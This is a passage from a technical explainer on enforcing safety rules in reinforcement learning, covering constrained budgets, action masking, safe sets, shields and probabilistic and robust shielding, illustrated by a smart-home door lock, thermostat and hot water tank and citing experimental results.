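where ε is the largest average cost advantage of the new policy in any state. With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, the second term is about 140. But a door that is never locked has a discounted cost of only 100, so for an agent that decides once a minute and looks an hour or two ahead, the bound can be too loose to guarantee anything. In practice the method does better than its bound. Achiam and colleagues trained simulated robots to move about while mostly keeping to their limits. Nangue Tasse and colleagues, who gave the same method a budget of zero in a harder obstacle course, report that the earlier methods they tested still often violated the constraints.

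Other algorithms convert the budget back into a penalty, maximizing the return minus λ × (cost − d). They raise λ while the cost is above the budget and lower it when the cost is below. The designer no longer has to guess λ, but the agent is still penalized only after the event. More recent work limits the cost of each step instead of the total. *Action Mapping for Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Environments with Constraints* (Theile, Dirnberger and colleagues, 2024) requires the cost of every transition to stay within its bound on every run the policy could produce. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also imposes its constraint at every time step. Under either definition, a six-hour lapse is a violation regardless of how the agent behaves during the rest of the year.

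A budget suits constraints such as room temperature, where small violations do little harm and can sensibly be added up. If the bedroom should be at 18 °C, ten minutes at 17.5 °C hurts nobody, and no heating system could prevent such a dip when a resident opens the window in January. The cost can be the number of degrees below 18 multiplied by the hours, with a budget of, say, two degree-hours a day. The agent can then let the room cool a little while electricity is expensive. Krasowski and colleagues similarly recommend soft constraints for settings in which unsafe actions cause no major damage, and note that these constraints need no explicit model of the surroundings. The household would also want a hard lower limit, because two degree-hours a day add up to 730 a year, enough to keep the bedroom at 3 °C for two days.

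The lock is different because the harm doesn't build up gradually and because the rule is certain. Reboul, Croissant and Halconruy (2026), in *Confessions of a Masked MDP*, criticize penalties for mixing a fixed fact, whether an action is permissible, with rewards, which are noisy and take many trials to estimate. They study agents that have to discover which actions are allowed, and even for those they see no reason to repeat a known violation. The agent in the example home doesn't have to discover the rule, because a program can tell from the current state that "unlock" is forbidden before the agent tries it.

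### Taking the command off the list

A mask lists the actions the agent may choose in the current state. In the eight states with nobody home, the agent may lock, heat or do nothing. In the other 16, it may choose any of the four actions.

How the mask works depends on how the agent chooses actions. A policy-gradient agent uses a neural network to give each action a score, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. The agent picks an action at random according to these probabilities. Learning adjusts the network so that actions followed by high returns become more probable.

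*A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) works through an example with four actions whose logits are all 1. The table uses the paper's numbers but renames the actions to match those in the home. The house is empty, the agent happens to choose "lock", and the return is 1.

| Action | Logit | Probability | Gradient | Masked logit | Masked probability | Masked gradient |
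|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lock | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Heat | 1 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 1 | 0.33 | −0.33 |
| Unlock | 1 | 0.25 | −0.25 | −100,000,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Do nothing | 1 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 1 | 0.33 | −0.33 |

Without a mask, each action has a probability of 0.25. The mask replaces the logit for "unlock" with −100,000,000 before the softmax. Since e to the power of −100,000,000 is effectively zero, the other three actions share the whole probability.

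The gradient columns give the direction in which learning moves each logit. Without the mask, the update raises the logit for "lock" and lowers the other three, including "unlock". With the mask, the gradient for "unlock" is zero because the large negative number is a constant that doesn't depend on the network. The network therefore learns nothing about "unlock" from this step.

Huang and Ontañón prove that policy gradient learning remains valid when a mask changes the action probabilities. For each logit, the mask either leaves it unchanged or replaces it with a constant. Both operations are differentiable, so the update is a true policy gradient for the masked policy, provided the update also uses the masked probabilities. *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research* (2025) uses minus infinity instead of a large negative number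 and makes the same point, that the mask belongs in the learning step as well as in choosing actions.

In theory, a mask is the limit of a penalty. *VAM* (2026), a case study on chess, notes that as the penalty for a move outside the mask grows to infinity, the best policy gives such moves a probability of zero. In practice, a penalized agent reaches that policy, if at all, only after many violations, all of which a mask would have prevented.

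### Two places for the mask in Q-learning

A Q-learning agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate Q(s, a), so the mask has to restrict which actions the agent can choose rather than set probabilities to zero. This includes the random choices made for exploration. The mask also has to restrict a second choice that is easier to forget, the term max Q(s′, a′) in the learning rule, which picks the best action a′ in the next state s′.

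Krasowski and colleagues specify that a′ must range only over the safe actions in s′. Suppose a designer omits this restriction. The table of estimates starts at zero, and the estimate for sending "unlock" to an empty house stays there however long the agent trains, because the agent never sends that command. Say one available action leads to an empty house where the best permitted action is worth −1, and another leads to a state worth −0.5. The agent should prefer the second action. But the unrestricted maximum includes the zero for "unlock", so the agent values the first state at 0 and prefers the first action. It never breaks the rule, but it keeps steering toward states that it overvalues because of a command it can't send.

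The update must also use the next state's mask. If a resident is at home at 08:10 and the house is empty at 08:11, "unlock" is on the list of allowed actions only for the first state. A program that reuses that list for the second state makes the same mistake, but it is harder to spot.

### What "zeroing" an action can mean

Descriptions of masking often say that it "zeroes" the forbidden actions. Whether this forbids anything depends on which number becomes zero.

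An action with zero probability is forbidden, but an action with a logit of zero is still possible because e⁰ is 1. In the four-action example, if "unlock" has a logit of 0 and the other three actions have logits of 1, the probability of "unlock" is about 11%. If the other three logits are −2, "unlock" becomes the most likely action, at 71%.

Setting a forbidden action's value to zero can be worse still. The example home's rewards are all zero or negative. At 17:25, with the residents five minutes away, "lock" and "do nothing" are each worth about −0.96 and "heat" slightly less. If a programmer multiplies the estimates by a mask of ones and zeros, these three stay the same and "unlock" becomes 0, which is now the highest value, so the agent unlocks the door. The same code would work in a home where all values are positive, so a test there would not reveal the fault. Setting the value of "unlock"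 to minus infinity works in both homes.

Something similar can happen with rewards and transitions. Reboul and colleagues describe a common practice of multiplying the rewards, the transition probabilities or both by a mask of ones and zeros. (Jarvis, the home controller, also zeroes transitions.) Because probabilities must add up to one, Reboul and colleagues send the missing probability to an extra "cemetery" state, which the process never leaves and where it earns nothing. Their rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the cemetery is the worst place to be. In the example home, an agent trained on that model would send the forbidden command at the first opportunity, because it would never lose another point once it was in the cemetery. Adding 1 to every reward outside the cemetery solves the problem.

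### The experiment with and without the mask

Huang and Ontañón tested masks against penalties in μRTS, a simplified real-time strategy game. The agent earns one point when its worker picks up a resource and another when the worker brings it to the base. Games last at most 200 steps. For each action, the agent chooses the map square of the unit that will act, the type of action and several details. Usually only the base and the worker can act, so a random choice of square is valid 12.5% of the time on a 4 × 4 map and about 0.3% of the time on a 24 × 24 map. The mask covered the choice of the acting unit and of the target of an attack, but not the other details.

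They compared four arrangements, training each for 500,000 steps with four random seeds. The first penalized each invalid action by 0, 0.01, 0.1 or 1 point. The second was masking as described above. The third, "naive" masking, used the mask to choose actions but left it out of the update. The fourth took agents trained with the mask and tested them without it. The table gives the average return per game, using the best result among the four penalties for the first arrangement.

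| Map | Best penalty | Mask | Naive mask | Mask removed | Invalid units chosen per game, mask removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 59.6 | 33.5 | 64 |
| 10 × 10 | 0.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 25.9 | 129 |
| 16 × 16 | 1.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 17.3 | 165 |
| 24 × 24 | 0.5 | 40.0 | 38.5 | 17.4 | 150 |

On the largest map, penalized agents earned at most 0.5, whatever the size of the penalty, while masked agents earned 40. The penalized agents learned to avoid invalid actions in most cases, but they hardly learned anything else. This was most extreme with a penalty of 1 point, where agents made no invalid choices but harvested nothing, even on the smallest map. On every map, masked agents found their first reward within 0.1% of the training time and mastered the task after 9% to 18% of it.

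Naive masking scores well in the table, and on the smallest map its agents crossed to the far side to harvest more. But its policy changed far more from one update to the next, and on the largest map it needed 49% of the training time to master the task. Huang and Ontañón expect it to do worse on harder problems.

The penalties failed on large maps because almost every possible action was invalid. The example home has four actions, of which at most one breaks the command rule, so the smallest map is the closer comparison for its lock. On that map, a penalty of 0.01 did as well as the mask but took longer, 14% of the training time against 9%. Faster learning is therefore a weaker reason to mask the lock than ruling out the forbidden command, which a penalty only discourages.

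Another difference makes the result for the removed mask more worrying in a home than in the game. An invalid action in μRTS wastes a turn because it is an order to a unit that doesn't exist or can't obey, whereas a lock in a home carries out the forbidden command.

### A masked agent need not have learned the rule

With the mask removed, return on the largest map fell from 40 to about 17, and the agents chose an invalid unit about 150 times in a game of at most 200 steps. Huang and Ontañón read this fairly favorably, since the agents still did useful work and far outperformed the penalized ones. For a safety rule, however, the number of invalid choices matters more than the return. The mask had kept the agents from ever picking an invalid unit in training, and without it they did so most of the time.

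Because the mask gives the logit for "unlock" in an empty house a zero gradient, experience in that state never lowers it. The logit keeps its initial value or shifts with what the agent learns in other states. If the agent learns to unlock the door when a resident arrives with shopping, the network may well extend this to the empty house, because no training experience there contradicts it. Only the mask contains the rule, so if the program that computes the mask crashes, or a software update drops it, the agent has no learned tendency to leave the lock alone.

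Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, found that performance collapsed more completely when the mask was removed. In Craftax, a survival game with 43 actions, their strongest type of agent scored 45.6 with its mask and −0.9 without it, while a comparable agent trained without a mask scored 43.9. In a simple task of walking through corridors and opening doors, masked agents scored close to the maximum of 1.0, but only 0.1 to 0.3 once the mask was removed. The networks' internal activity in states where an action was valid closely resembled their activity in states where it wasn't, with a correlation of 0.8 or more. They had not learned to tell the two apart, because the mask had always ruled out the invalid actions.

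Without a mask, training lowers the probability of an action that is wrong in most of the states the agent visits. Because a neural network uses the same weights for all states, the probability also falls in states the agent hasn't reached yet, including those where the action is right. In the same study, Zabounidis and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the probability in an unvisited state falls exponentially, to at most e⁻ᴷ/n, where K is the total downward push from training and n is the number of actions. In the corridor task, the probability that an agent next to a closed door would open it fell from 0.09 to below 0.001.

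For the example home, this is an argument against teaching the lock rule by penalty alone. The house is empty for hours every working day, and if the agent uses a neural network, each penalty for unlocking it then also lowers the probability of "unlock" in other situations. Smoke at night is rare, so by the time it happens, the agent may have almost stopped choosing "unlock", even though the command would help. A table with 96 separate estimates doesn't have this problem, because changing one estimate doesn't affect the others. A mask avoids the problem by keeping "unlock" out of the updates for the empty house, but it doesn't teach the agent to use the command when there is smoke.

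As a remedy, Zabounidis and colleagues train with the mask and also train the network to predict which actions the mask allows. If the true mask is missing later, the predictions take its place. In Craftax, agents that used predicted masks scored 43.2 instead of −0.9, and the predictions were 99% accurate. That accuracy is excellent for a game, but for a lock that makes 540 decisions in a working day, a 1% error rate, if spread evenly, would mean about five wrong predictions a day of whether "unlock" is allowed. A learned mask is a reasonable backup, but it shouldn't replace an exact one that a program can compute from the rule.

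A simpler answer is to always run the agent with its mask. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) covers filters that correct a controller's commands. It acknowledges that an agent may come to depend on the filter and perform poorly without it, but considers this harmless as long as the filter stays in use. For a lock, this means treating the mask as part of the lock's safety equipment and giving the lock a fixed response if the mask fails, such as refusing all commands from the agent.

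The agent can also learn the rule without ever breaking it. It can propose any command, but a separate component replaces forbidden ones before they reach the lock. The designer can penalize the agent for proposing them, so that it learns to stop while the door stays locked. Krasowski and colleagues compared ways of enforcing hard limits on a simulated pendulum and a simulated quadrotor, using five learning algorithms. All the methods kept the systems safe. Replacing unsafe actions gave the best average performance, and adding a penalty whenever the safety check intervened improved training further.

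### What belongs on the list

For the command rule, the mask only has to remove "unlock" from the available actions when nobody is home. The rule "locked whenever nobody is home" also requires the agent to act, so at 08:11 the correct mask allows only "lock", which delays any heating action by a minute.

Krasowski and colleagues point out that taking no action usually counts as one of the actions, so a mask can exclude it like any other. Programmers tend to overlook this because sending no command feels like the safe default. Theile and colleagues mention a method that replaces each unsafe action with a null action. That suits a robot arm that can stop where it is, but in a house with an unlocked front door, a null action leaves the door unlocked.

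When an agent controls several devices at once, using a separate mask for each can also allow unsafe combinations of commands. Suppose an oven and an electric heater share a circuit that can supply only one of them at a time. When both are off, either can safely be turned on, so the masks allow both commands. An agent that independently chooses each command with probability one half will send both a quarter of the time and blow the fuse. Separate masks could prevent this only by keeping one appliance off altogether.

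A joint mask lists combinations of commands, so it can exclude exactly the bad one, but the list grows exponentially with the number of devices. Ten devices with two commands each have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 joint actions, and twenty have more than a million. Huang and Ontañón's largest map has about three billion complete actions, so they let the network choose each component separately, which takes only 1,188 outputs. The resulting mask was only partial, and the agent could still combine a valid unit with details that made no sense for it. In a home, the agent can instead choose commands one device at a time, and the program can recompute the mask after each choice. Once the agent has picked "oven on", the heater's list no longer includes "on". The example home avoids the problem because its agent sends at most one command a minute.

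Masks also need a finite list of actions. Theile and colleagues call masking straightforward for discrete actions and significantly harder for continuous ones, such as a thermostat setting. Krasowski and colleagues propose rescaling the full range to fit the permitted one. If the agent can request 10 to 30 °C and the household permits 16 to 24 °C, a request for 30 becomes 24 and a request for 25 becomes 22. The result is always within the limits, but a request for 22, which was already permitted, becomes 20.8.

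Finally, the list of allowed actions may be empty. If one rule requires the door to be locked while everyone is asleep and another requires it to be unlocked when there is smoke, no action satisfies both rules when there is smoke at 02:10 and everyone is asleep. In the softmax version, all four logits become −100,000,000. The softmax depends only on the differences between logits, which are now zero, so every action has a probability of 0.25 again. The agent can then take any of the forbidden actions, unless the program checks for this case. If the mask uses minus infinity instead, the calculation fails visibly.

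A single rule can also leave the list of allowed actions empty. If the last resident goes out and leaves the door open, no command will make the house both closed and locked, and it is too late for a mask to help. Krasowski and colleagues therefore count an action as safe only if every state it can lead to is safe and has at least one safe action available.

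## Planning ahead so that a safe action always remains

The simplest mask checks only one step ahead and removes each action that would break the rule in the next state. If a device needs time to do its job, this mask can allow an action that doesn't break the rule immediately but makes a later violation unavoidable.

Suppose the household fits a motor to the front door and gives the agent a fifth command, "close". The home takes a reading every ten seconds, and the agent sends one command after each reading. Closing the door takes two commands, and throwing the bolt takes a third. The 30-second rule now requires the door to be closed as well as locked. While nobody is home, the door must not stay open or unlocked for more than 30 seconds. As before, the timer starts at 30 and drops by ten at each reading, and the home breaks the rule if the door is still open or unlocked at the reading after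 the timer reaches 10.

One warm morning the last resident walks out and leaves the door open. Fresh air saves on cooling, so the agent does nothing. The one-step mask allows this, because at the next reading the timer will be at 20 and no violation will have occurred. But the agent then needs three commands and has time for only two, so it can't prevent the violation 20 seconds later. Alshiekh and colleagues make the same point with a car that has to brake long before it reaches the edge of a cliff.

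### The safe set

The safe set contains the states from which the agent can keep the rule for ever, whatever its surroundings do. To find it, a program starts with all permitted states and deletes those from which the agent can't be sure of staying among the rest. Each deletion can make other states hopeless, so the program repeats the step until nothing changes:

W₀ = all permitted states

Wₙ₊₁ = the states in Wₙ that have at least one action leading only to states in Wₙ, whatever the surroundings do

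If the home has finitely many states, the procedure always ends because it can remove only finitely many. The table shows the result for the motorized door while the house is empty, assuming nobody touches the door.

| Timer | Door open | Door half closed | Door closed but unlocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | stays | stays | stays |
| 20 | goes in round 2 | stays | stays |
| 10 | goes in round 1 | goes in round 1 | stays |

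With the timer at 10, only a closed door can be secure by the next reading, so the other two states in that row are deleted first. An open door with the timer at 20 leads to one of those two states, so it is deleted next. An open door with the timer at 30 can still become a half-closed door with the timer at 20, which is in the set, so it stays and the deletions stop. Every state with somebody home also stays, because the worst the residents can do is walk out and leave the door open, which starts the timer in a state from which the agent can still succeed.

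A shield allows an action only if every state it could lead to is in the safe set. With the door open and the timer at 30, it allows only "close". If the residents shut the door behind them, the agent may issue two other commands before it has to lock the door.

The same procedure also identifies rules that no shield can enforce. One example is "locked whenever nobody is home" in the original 24-state home, with one reading a minute. The procedure starts by removing the four states that break the rule. The first round removes the eight states with somebody awake, since a resident can unlock the door and walk out within a minute, whatever command the agent sends. The second round removes the other 12, because sleeping residents can wake up and absent ones can come home. The safe set is then empty, so no agent can guarantee this rule while residents come and go freely.

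### A game against the surroundings

Alshiekh and colleagues compute the safe set by solving a game between the agent and its surroundings. In each round, the surroundings determine what the sensors report next, such as "nobody home", and the agent chooses an action. The agent loses if the home ever enters a forbidden state and wins otherwise. The game has no probabilities, so the surroundings can produce any events possible in the home, however unlikely. Treating them as an opponent doesn't imply that the residents want the door left open.

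The program builds the game from two automata. The safety automaton tracks the rule, and the abstraction is a simplified model of how the home can behave, which leaves out whatever is irrelevant to the rule. For example, a shield for the front door needs to know how long the motor takes to close the door, but not the temperature of the bedroom. Each state of the game combines one state from each automaton.

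Alshiekh and colleagues prove two properties of the resulting shield. The first is correctness, meaning that if the home starts in the safe set and behaves as the abstraction describes, it never breaks the rule and the agent always has an action available. This holds because the set is built so that every state in it has an action that leads only to states in the set. The proof doesn't depend on what the agent has learned, so the guarantee applies throughout training, including at the very start.

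The second property is least interference. The shield blocks an action only if, in some possible home consistent with the abstraction and everything observed so far, that action would create a real chance of a violation that no later behavior could remove. The proof constructs such a home by giving every development that the abstraction allows a positive probability. Any safety violation occurs after finitely many steps, so it also has a positive probability in that home. The blocked action may still be safe in the actual home. For example, even if the residents never leave the door open, the shield will prepare for an open door unless somebody writes their habit into the abstraction.

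An algorithm that finds the best policy in an ordinary MDP also finds the best policy that uses only actions the shield allows, provided the agent can observe the shield's state. For the motorized door, that state includes the timer.

### The hot water tank

Alshiekh and colleagues work through a device that many homes have, a hot water tank. It holds 100 liters. While the inlet valve is open, between 1 and 2 liters flow in every second, and while it is closed, nothing does. Between 0 and 1 liter flows out every second. The tank must never run dry or overflow, and the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. A heater keeps the water warm, and its energy use depends on the water level in a way the agent has to discover. The rule has four parts:

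G (level > 0)

G (level < 100)

G ((open ∧ X closed) → (XX closed ∧ XXX closed))

G ((closed ∧ X open) → (XX open ∧ XXX open))

The last line means that if the valve is closed now and open a second later, it stays open for the two seconds after that.

The shield has to allow for the fastest inflow and no outflow, which together raise the level by 2 liters a second. Once the valve opens, it stays open for three seconds, so the level may rise by 6 liters before the agent can do anything about it:

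| Level when the valve opens | After 1 second | After 2 seconds | After 3 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93 | 95 | 97 | 99 |
| 94 | 96 | 98 | 100 |
| 97 | 99 | 101 | 103 |

If the valve opens at 93 liters, the level reaches at most 99 before the valve can close again. If it opens at 94, the level can reach 100, which breaks the second part of the rule. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve above 93 liters. A one-step mask would allow it even at 97, because the level is at most 99 one second later. Closing the valve then would break the three-second rule, and leaving it open may flood the tank.

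The lower limit works the same way. Once closed, the valve must also stay closed for three seconds, and up to 3 liters may flow out in that time. Closing it at 3 liters could therefore empty the tank, so the shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4. The level can't fall while the valve is open, because at least 1 liter a second flows in and at most 1 flows out.

The 93-liter limit applies to opening the valve. A valve that has already been open for three seconds may stay open at up to 97 liters, because it can close a second later. The shield has to track the valve's timing as well as the water level, so the game has 602 states, most of them safe. The program computes the shield in less than a second.

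To test the shield, Alshiekh and colleagues simulated a tank whose energy use had several local minima, so an agent could easily settle on a mediocre water level. They trained agents with Q-learning and with SARSA, a similar method that updates its estimates using the action the agent actually takes next. All the agents found the best policy, but those with a shield took significantly less time, presumably because they lost none to overflows and dry tanks.

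Their other experiments mostly gave similar results. Without a shield, a simulated car learning to drive around a block was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded car learned faster and never crashed. In a submarine game, the shield didn't change the score, but it stopped the agent from breaking the two rules about surfacing. These are small simulated tasks, and computing a shield took two seconds or less in every case where they report the time.

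### Removing, replacing or projecting an unsafe action

A shield can work like a mask that looks ahead, removing unsafe actions before the agent chooses. It can also let the agent choose freely and then replace an unsafe choice. For continuous settings, a third option is projection, in which the shield replaces an unsafe setting a with â, the safe setting closest to a.

The thermostat example from the discussion of masks shows the differences. The agent can request 10 to 30 °C, and the household permits 16 to 24 °C. Removing the forbidden temperatures means rescaling the agent's requests to fit the permitted range.

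| Method | Agent requests 30 °C | Agent requests 22 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Removal by rescaling | 24 | 20.8 |
| Replacement with a random safe setting | anything from 16 to 24 | 22 |
| Replacement with a fixed fallback of 20 | 20 | 22 |
| Projection | 24 | 22 |

Projection stays closest to the action the agent chose, but it needs a way to measure the distance between actions. Krasowski and colleagues point out that such a measure may not exist for discrete actions. "Lock" is no nearer to "heat" than to "do nothing", so the front door needs removal or replacement instead.

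Replacing unsafe actions has a practical advantage in homes, because it works on an agent that has finished learning and has no information about the shield. A household could put such a shield between a finished product and the lock. Alshiekh and colleagues also let the agent submit a ranked list of actions, and the shield executes the first safe one. In one of their grid worlds, only agents that ranked three actions and received no penalty for unsafe proposals found the shortest path.

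If the shield replaces the agent's proposed "unlock" with "lock", though, the agent could learn from either action. Krasowski and colleagues compare four ways to handle this. The agent can credit the result to its own proposal, do the same but subtract a penalty, credit the result to the action the shield executed, or learn from both the penalized proposal and the executed action.

Their pendulum and quadrotor experiments also covered these answers. All methods used the same safe set, with ten random seeds for each combination. The quadrotor has to hover in gusts of wind. In test flights after training, three of the five unprotected algorithms had violation rates of 94% to 96%. The discrete version of PPO, a policy-gradient algorithm, had no violations and scored as well as its best protected version. Protection therefore isn't always necessary for a good final policy, but a designer can't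 know in advance which algorithm will produce one without it.

Although replacement did best on average, the order depended on the algorithm. With TD3, an algorithm for continuous actions, removal scored −0.16, random replacement −0.19 and projection −0.25 (higher is better). With DQN, a deep version of Q-learning, random replacement scored −0.05, projection −0.09 and removal −0.15. Projection also intervened far more often, changing 52% of the agent's actions with one algorithm, against 5% for random replacement. This is probably because projection moves the agent only just inside the limit, where its next proposal can easily be unsafe too. Krasowski and colleagues observed that the range of safe actions could become very small after a few unsafe proposals in a row, and that rounding errors sometimes left the projection without a solution.

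Which actions the agent learned from mattered about as much. When the continuous version of PPO credited results to the executed actions, random replacement had to intervene in 86% of steps. This fell to 23% when PPO credited results to its own proposed actions, and to 10% when a penalty was also added. PPO assumes that its training data come from its own current policy, and replacement actions violate that assumption.

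Krasowski and colleagues recommend replacement for most continuous problems and call removal particularly easy to implement for discrete ones. They advise against projection unless a suitable controller already exists. Removal is the natural choice for a lock with four or five commands, since checking every command takes almost no computation. With many commands, replacement takes less computation than removal, because the shield only has to check the proposed command and have one safe alternative available.

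### What the proof assumes

The guarantee applies to the home as the abstraction describes it, so the abstraction must include everything that happens in the real home. It may also include things that never happen, though these make the shield stricter than necessary.

Suppose the motorized door takes 30 seconds to close instead of 20, perhaps because the hinges are stiff in winter. From fully open, the agent now needs four commands but has time for only three, so an open door with the timer at 30 is no longer in the safe set. The residents can produce that state by walking out, so all states with an open door and somebody home leave the safe set too. The states with a closed door and somebody home follow, because a resident can open the door, and then the states with a secure, empty house, because the residents can return, which leaves the safe set empty. If the designer knows about the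 stiff hinges, the program reports that no shield exists, and the household can extend the limit to 40 seconds. If the designer doesn't know, the program produces a shield with a valid proof, but the agent breaks the rule on cold mornings.

When the sensors report something that the abstraction rules out, the game that Alshiekh and colleagues use to construct a shield moves to a "paradise state", from which the agent always wins. This is logical because the shield only has to work in homes that match the abstraction, but it also means that every action counts as safe from then on. A shield for a real lock should instead treat such a reading as a fault and switch to a fixed response.

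Krasowski and colleagues add that the shield needs an estimate of the home's state that is accurate to within a known margin of error, so the sensors need checking too. They also describe a common way of weakening the rule, in which violations that others cause and the agent can't prevent don't count against it. This makes "locked whenever nobody is home" achievable again, but a burglar could still get in through a door that someone else left open and the agent couldn't lock.

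### Accepting a small risk

Some possibilities are too unlikely to plan for but too real to leave out. A bolt can jam. If the abstraction includes this, the opponent in the game can jam the bolt at every attempt, and the safe set is empty once more. Probabilistic shields deal with this by measuring risk. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* defines the risk of an action as the probability of eventually breaking the rule if the agent takes that action now and behaves as safely as possible afterwards:

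risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × (lowest achievable probability of a violation from s′)

The sum runs over all possible next states s′. The shield allows an action if its risk is at most a threshold δ. If no action meets the threshold, it allows the least risky ones.

Suppose the bolt jams in 1% of attempts, independently each time. On one departure, the residents have shut the door and the timer is at 20, so the agent has time for two attempts. If it locks now, the risk that both attempts fail is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. If it waits, it has only one attempt, and the risk is 0.01. A threshold of 0.01 allows the agent to wait, while a threshold of 0.001 makes it lock at once. If the residents leave the door open, the agent has time for at most one attempt. No action then meets the stricter threshold, so the shield falls back on "close", the least risky command.

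The same work introduces MiniGridSafe, a collection of small grid worlds for testing shields. One of them is the slippery ground near lava where an unprotected agent kept breaking the safety rule throughout training. The agent has a 10% chance of slipping in the direction the ground tilts. It gains a point for reaching the goal and loses one for falling into the lava. With a shield threshold of either 0.01 or 0.001, the agent earned high rewards early in training and fell only a few times. The falls are consistent with the theory, since both thresholds leave some risk.

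In the other grid world, a patrolling opponent tries to catch the agent. Here the threshold was 0, and the shield allowed for the worst possible moves by the opponent, although the opponent followed a fixed route. The shielded agent soon reached the goal reliably and kept avoiding the opponent. The unprotected agent never learned to avoid capture effectively, and its reward stayed low. All results are averages over five training runs. The software generates the model for these grid worlds automatically, but somebody still has to write the model for a real home. The current version also lists every state individually, which limits it to small models.

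### Small risks add up

A threshold on the risk of each action doesn't limit the total risk. An agent that always waits until the last moment to lock takes a 1% risk at each departure, which a threshold of 0.01 allows every time. After 300 departures, the probability of at least one violation is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%.

Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*. They compared three types of shield: a strict one that allows only the safest actions, one that limits how much risk each action may add, and a new type that tracks the risk of all the behavior it allows. The table gives results for agents that had learned to maximize reward without regard to safety.

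| Task | Limit on total risk | Strict shield: choices allowed | Limit per action: total risk | Limit per action: choices allowed | New shield: total risk | New shield: choices allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery corridor with a pit | 0.2 | 2.0% | 0.125 | 73.5% | 0.125 | 93.6% |
| Power management on a battery | 0.01 | 77.1% | 0.479 | 100% | 0.010 | 79.0% |
| Drone delivery | 0.2 | 20.7% | 0.240 | 100% | 0.160 | 53.8% |

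In the power management task, the per-action limit blocked no actions, and the total risk was 48 times what it should have been. The MiniGridSafe threshold also applies to each action separately, so setting it to 0.01 doesn't mean a 1% risk for a whole run.

Heck and colleagues also prove that a shield of this kind can't have both classical guarantees once some risk is acceptable. Suppose the residents come home by car on half of all days and on foot on the other half, and the total risk may be at most 50%. On either kind of day, the agent can do something reckless that is certain to break the rule. An agent that is reckless only on car days stays within the limit, as does one that is reckless only on walking days, so a shield that never interferes with a safe agent must let both act. But then it also lets through an agent that is reckless every day, because it can observe only what the agent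 does that day, not what the agent would have done on the other kind of day.

Such a shield must fix in advance which risks it allows. The new shields start out strict and add choices the agent has proposed, one at a time, as long as the worst-case total risk of everything allowed so far stays within the limit. The version that works during use blocks a new choice the first time and may allow it from the next run onward. Allowing it immediately would be unsafe, because the shield would add recklessness on car days when it was a car day and recklessness on foot days when it was a foot day, so the agent could be reckless every time.

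### When nobody knows the probabilities

These calculations treat the 1% chance of a jam as known, but in practice somebody has to estimate it. If a lock has worked in all 100 tests, the obvious estimate of that chance is zero, and a shield based on this estimate ignores jams.

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, replace each estimate with an interval that contains the true value with high confidence. They use Clopper–Pearson intervals, a standard method for counted successes and failures. After n tests without a jam, the upper end of the 95% interval is

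1 − 0.025^(1/n)

which is 3.6% for 100 tests and 0.37% for 1,000. The shield then assumes the worst probabilities within the intervals. More tests narrow the intervals and let the shield allow more. No number of tests proves that a jam is impossible, however, so a designer who wants to exclude one has to assume a minimum probability for anything that can happen at all. A model of a whole home also has many probabilities, and for all the intervals to be right at once with 95% confidence, each of them has to be wider than in this example.

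This shield also handles the accumulation of risk differently. It starts with a budget for the probability of a violation, and with each action the agent must specify how to divide what is left among the possible next states. In the car example, the agent would specify in the morning how much of the 50% it reserves for each kind of day, which is information that a shield that monitors only the actual day lacks. This information lets Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy the shield allows is safe and, under some conditions, that the agent loses little or no reward compared with the best safe policy.

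They tested the method on two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world with bombs, and Pac-Man, with between 10 and 20,000 samples for each combination of state and action. Their shields met the required level of safety throughout. Agents with shields based on simple estimates often earned good rewards but frequently missed that level with few or moderate numbers of samples. The robust shields were more cautious, so their agents earned less when samples were few, and in one version of Pac-Man the intervals were at first so wide that no shield could meet the requirement. Each measurement of safety used only 15 test runs, so the proof is stronger evidence than the experiments.

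The samples are hard to collect in a home because the method needs data on every action in every state that matters for the rule, including "unlock" in an empty house. A manufacturer can test a lock thousands of times on a bench, but those tests don't provide data on when a particular family comes and goes.

### Correcting the model during use

The last option is to improve the model while the shield is working. The shields of Heck and colleagues that grow during use learn which choices to allow, but they don't improve the model, which they assume is already right. In their discussion of related work, Heck and colleagues describe methods that build an approximate safety model while the agent trains. These methods can give a guarantee only if the learned model has a proven bound on its error.

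Krasowski and colleagues describe an older approach by Fulton and Platzer that starts from several candidate models and checks them against what happens. Its guarantee holds as long as at least one candidate is correct at all times. For the motorized door, the candidates could be closing times of 20, 30 and 40 seconds. The shield would have to plan for the slowest door it can't yet rule out. While 40 seconds remains possible, the 30-second limit leaves it no safe set. If it plans for 20 seconds instead, it won't discover that the hinges are stiff until the door closes too slowly, and by then the empty house may have been open for too long.

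## People, sensors and devices the agent does not control

A mask can ensure that the agent never unlocks an empty house, but the house can still end up unlocked, letting a stranger walk in, because the agent doesn't fully control the lock. A resident can unlock the door by hand and leave, or another app can send an unlock command. The agent's own lock command can also fail if the bolt jams or if a power cut shuts down the hub before it passes the command on.

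### Events that a supervisor can and cannot block

Supervisory control theory is a branch of engineering for systems that change through separate events. A supervisor can disable controllable events, such as the agent's "unlock" command, but not uncontrollable events, such as a resident turning the lock or the last person leaving. Raman, Shagrithaya and Bhatnagar (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning for Task Specifications with Action-Constraints*, apply this theory to learning agents. The theory lets a designer test, before training, whether a supervisor could enforce a given rule.

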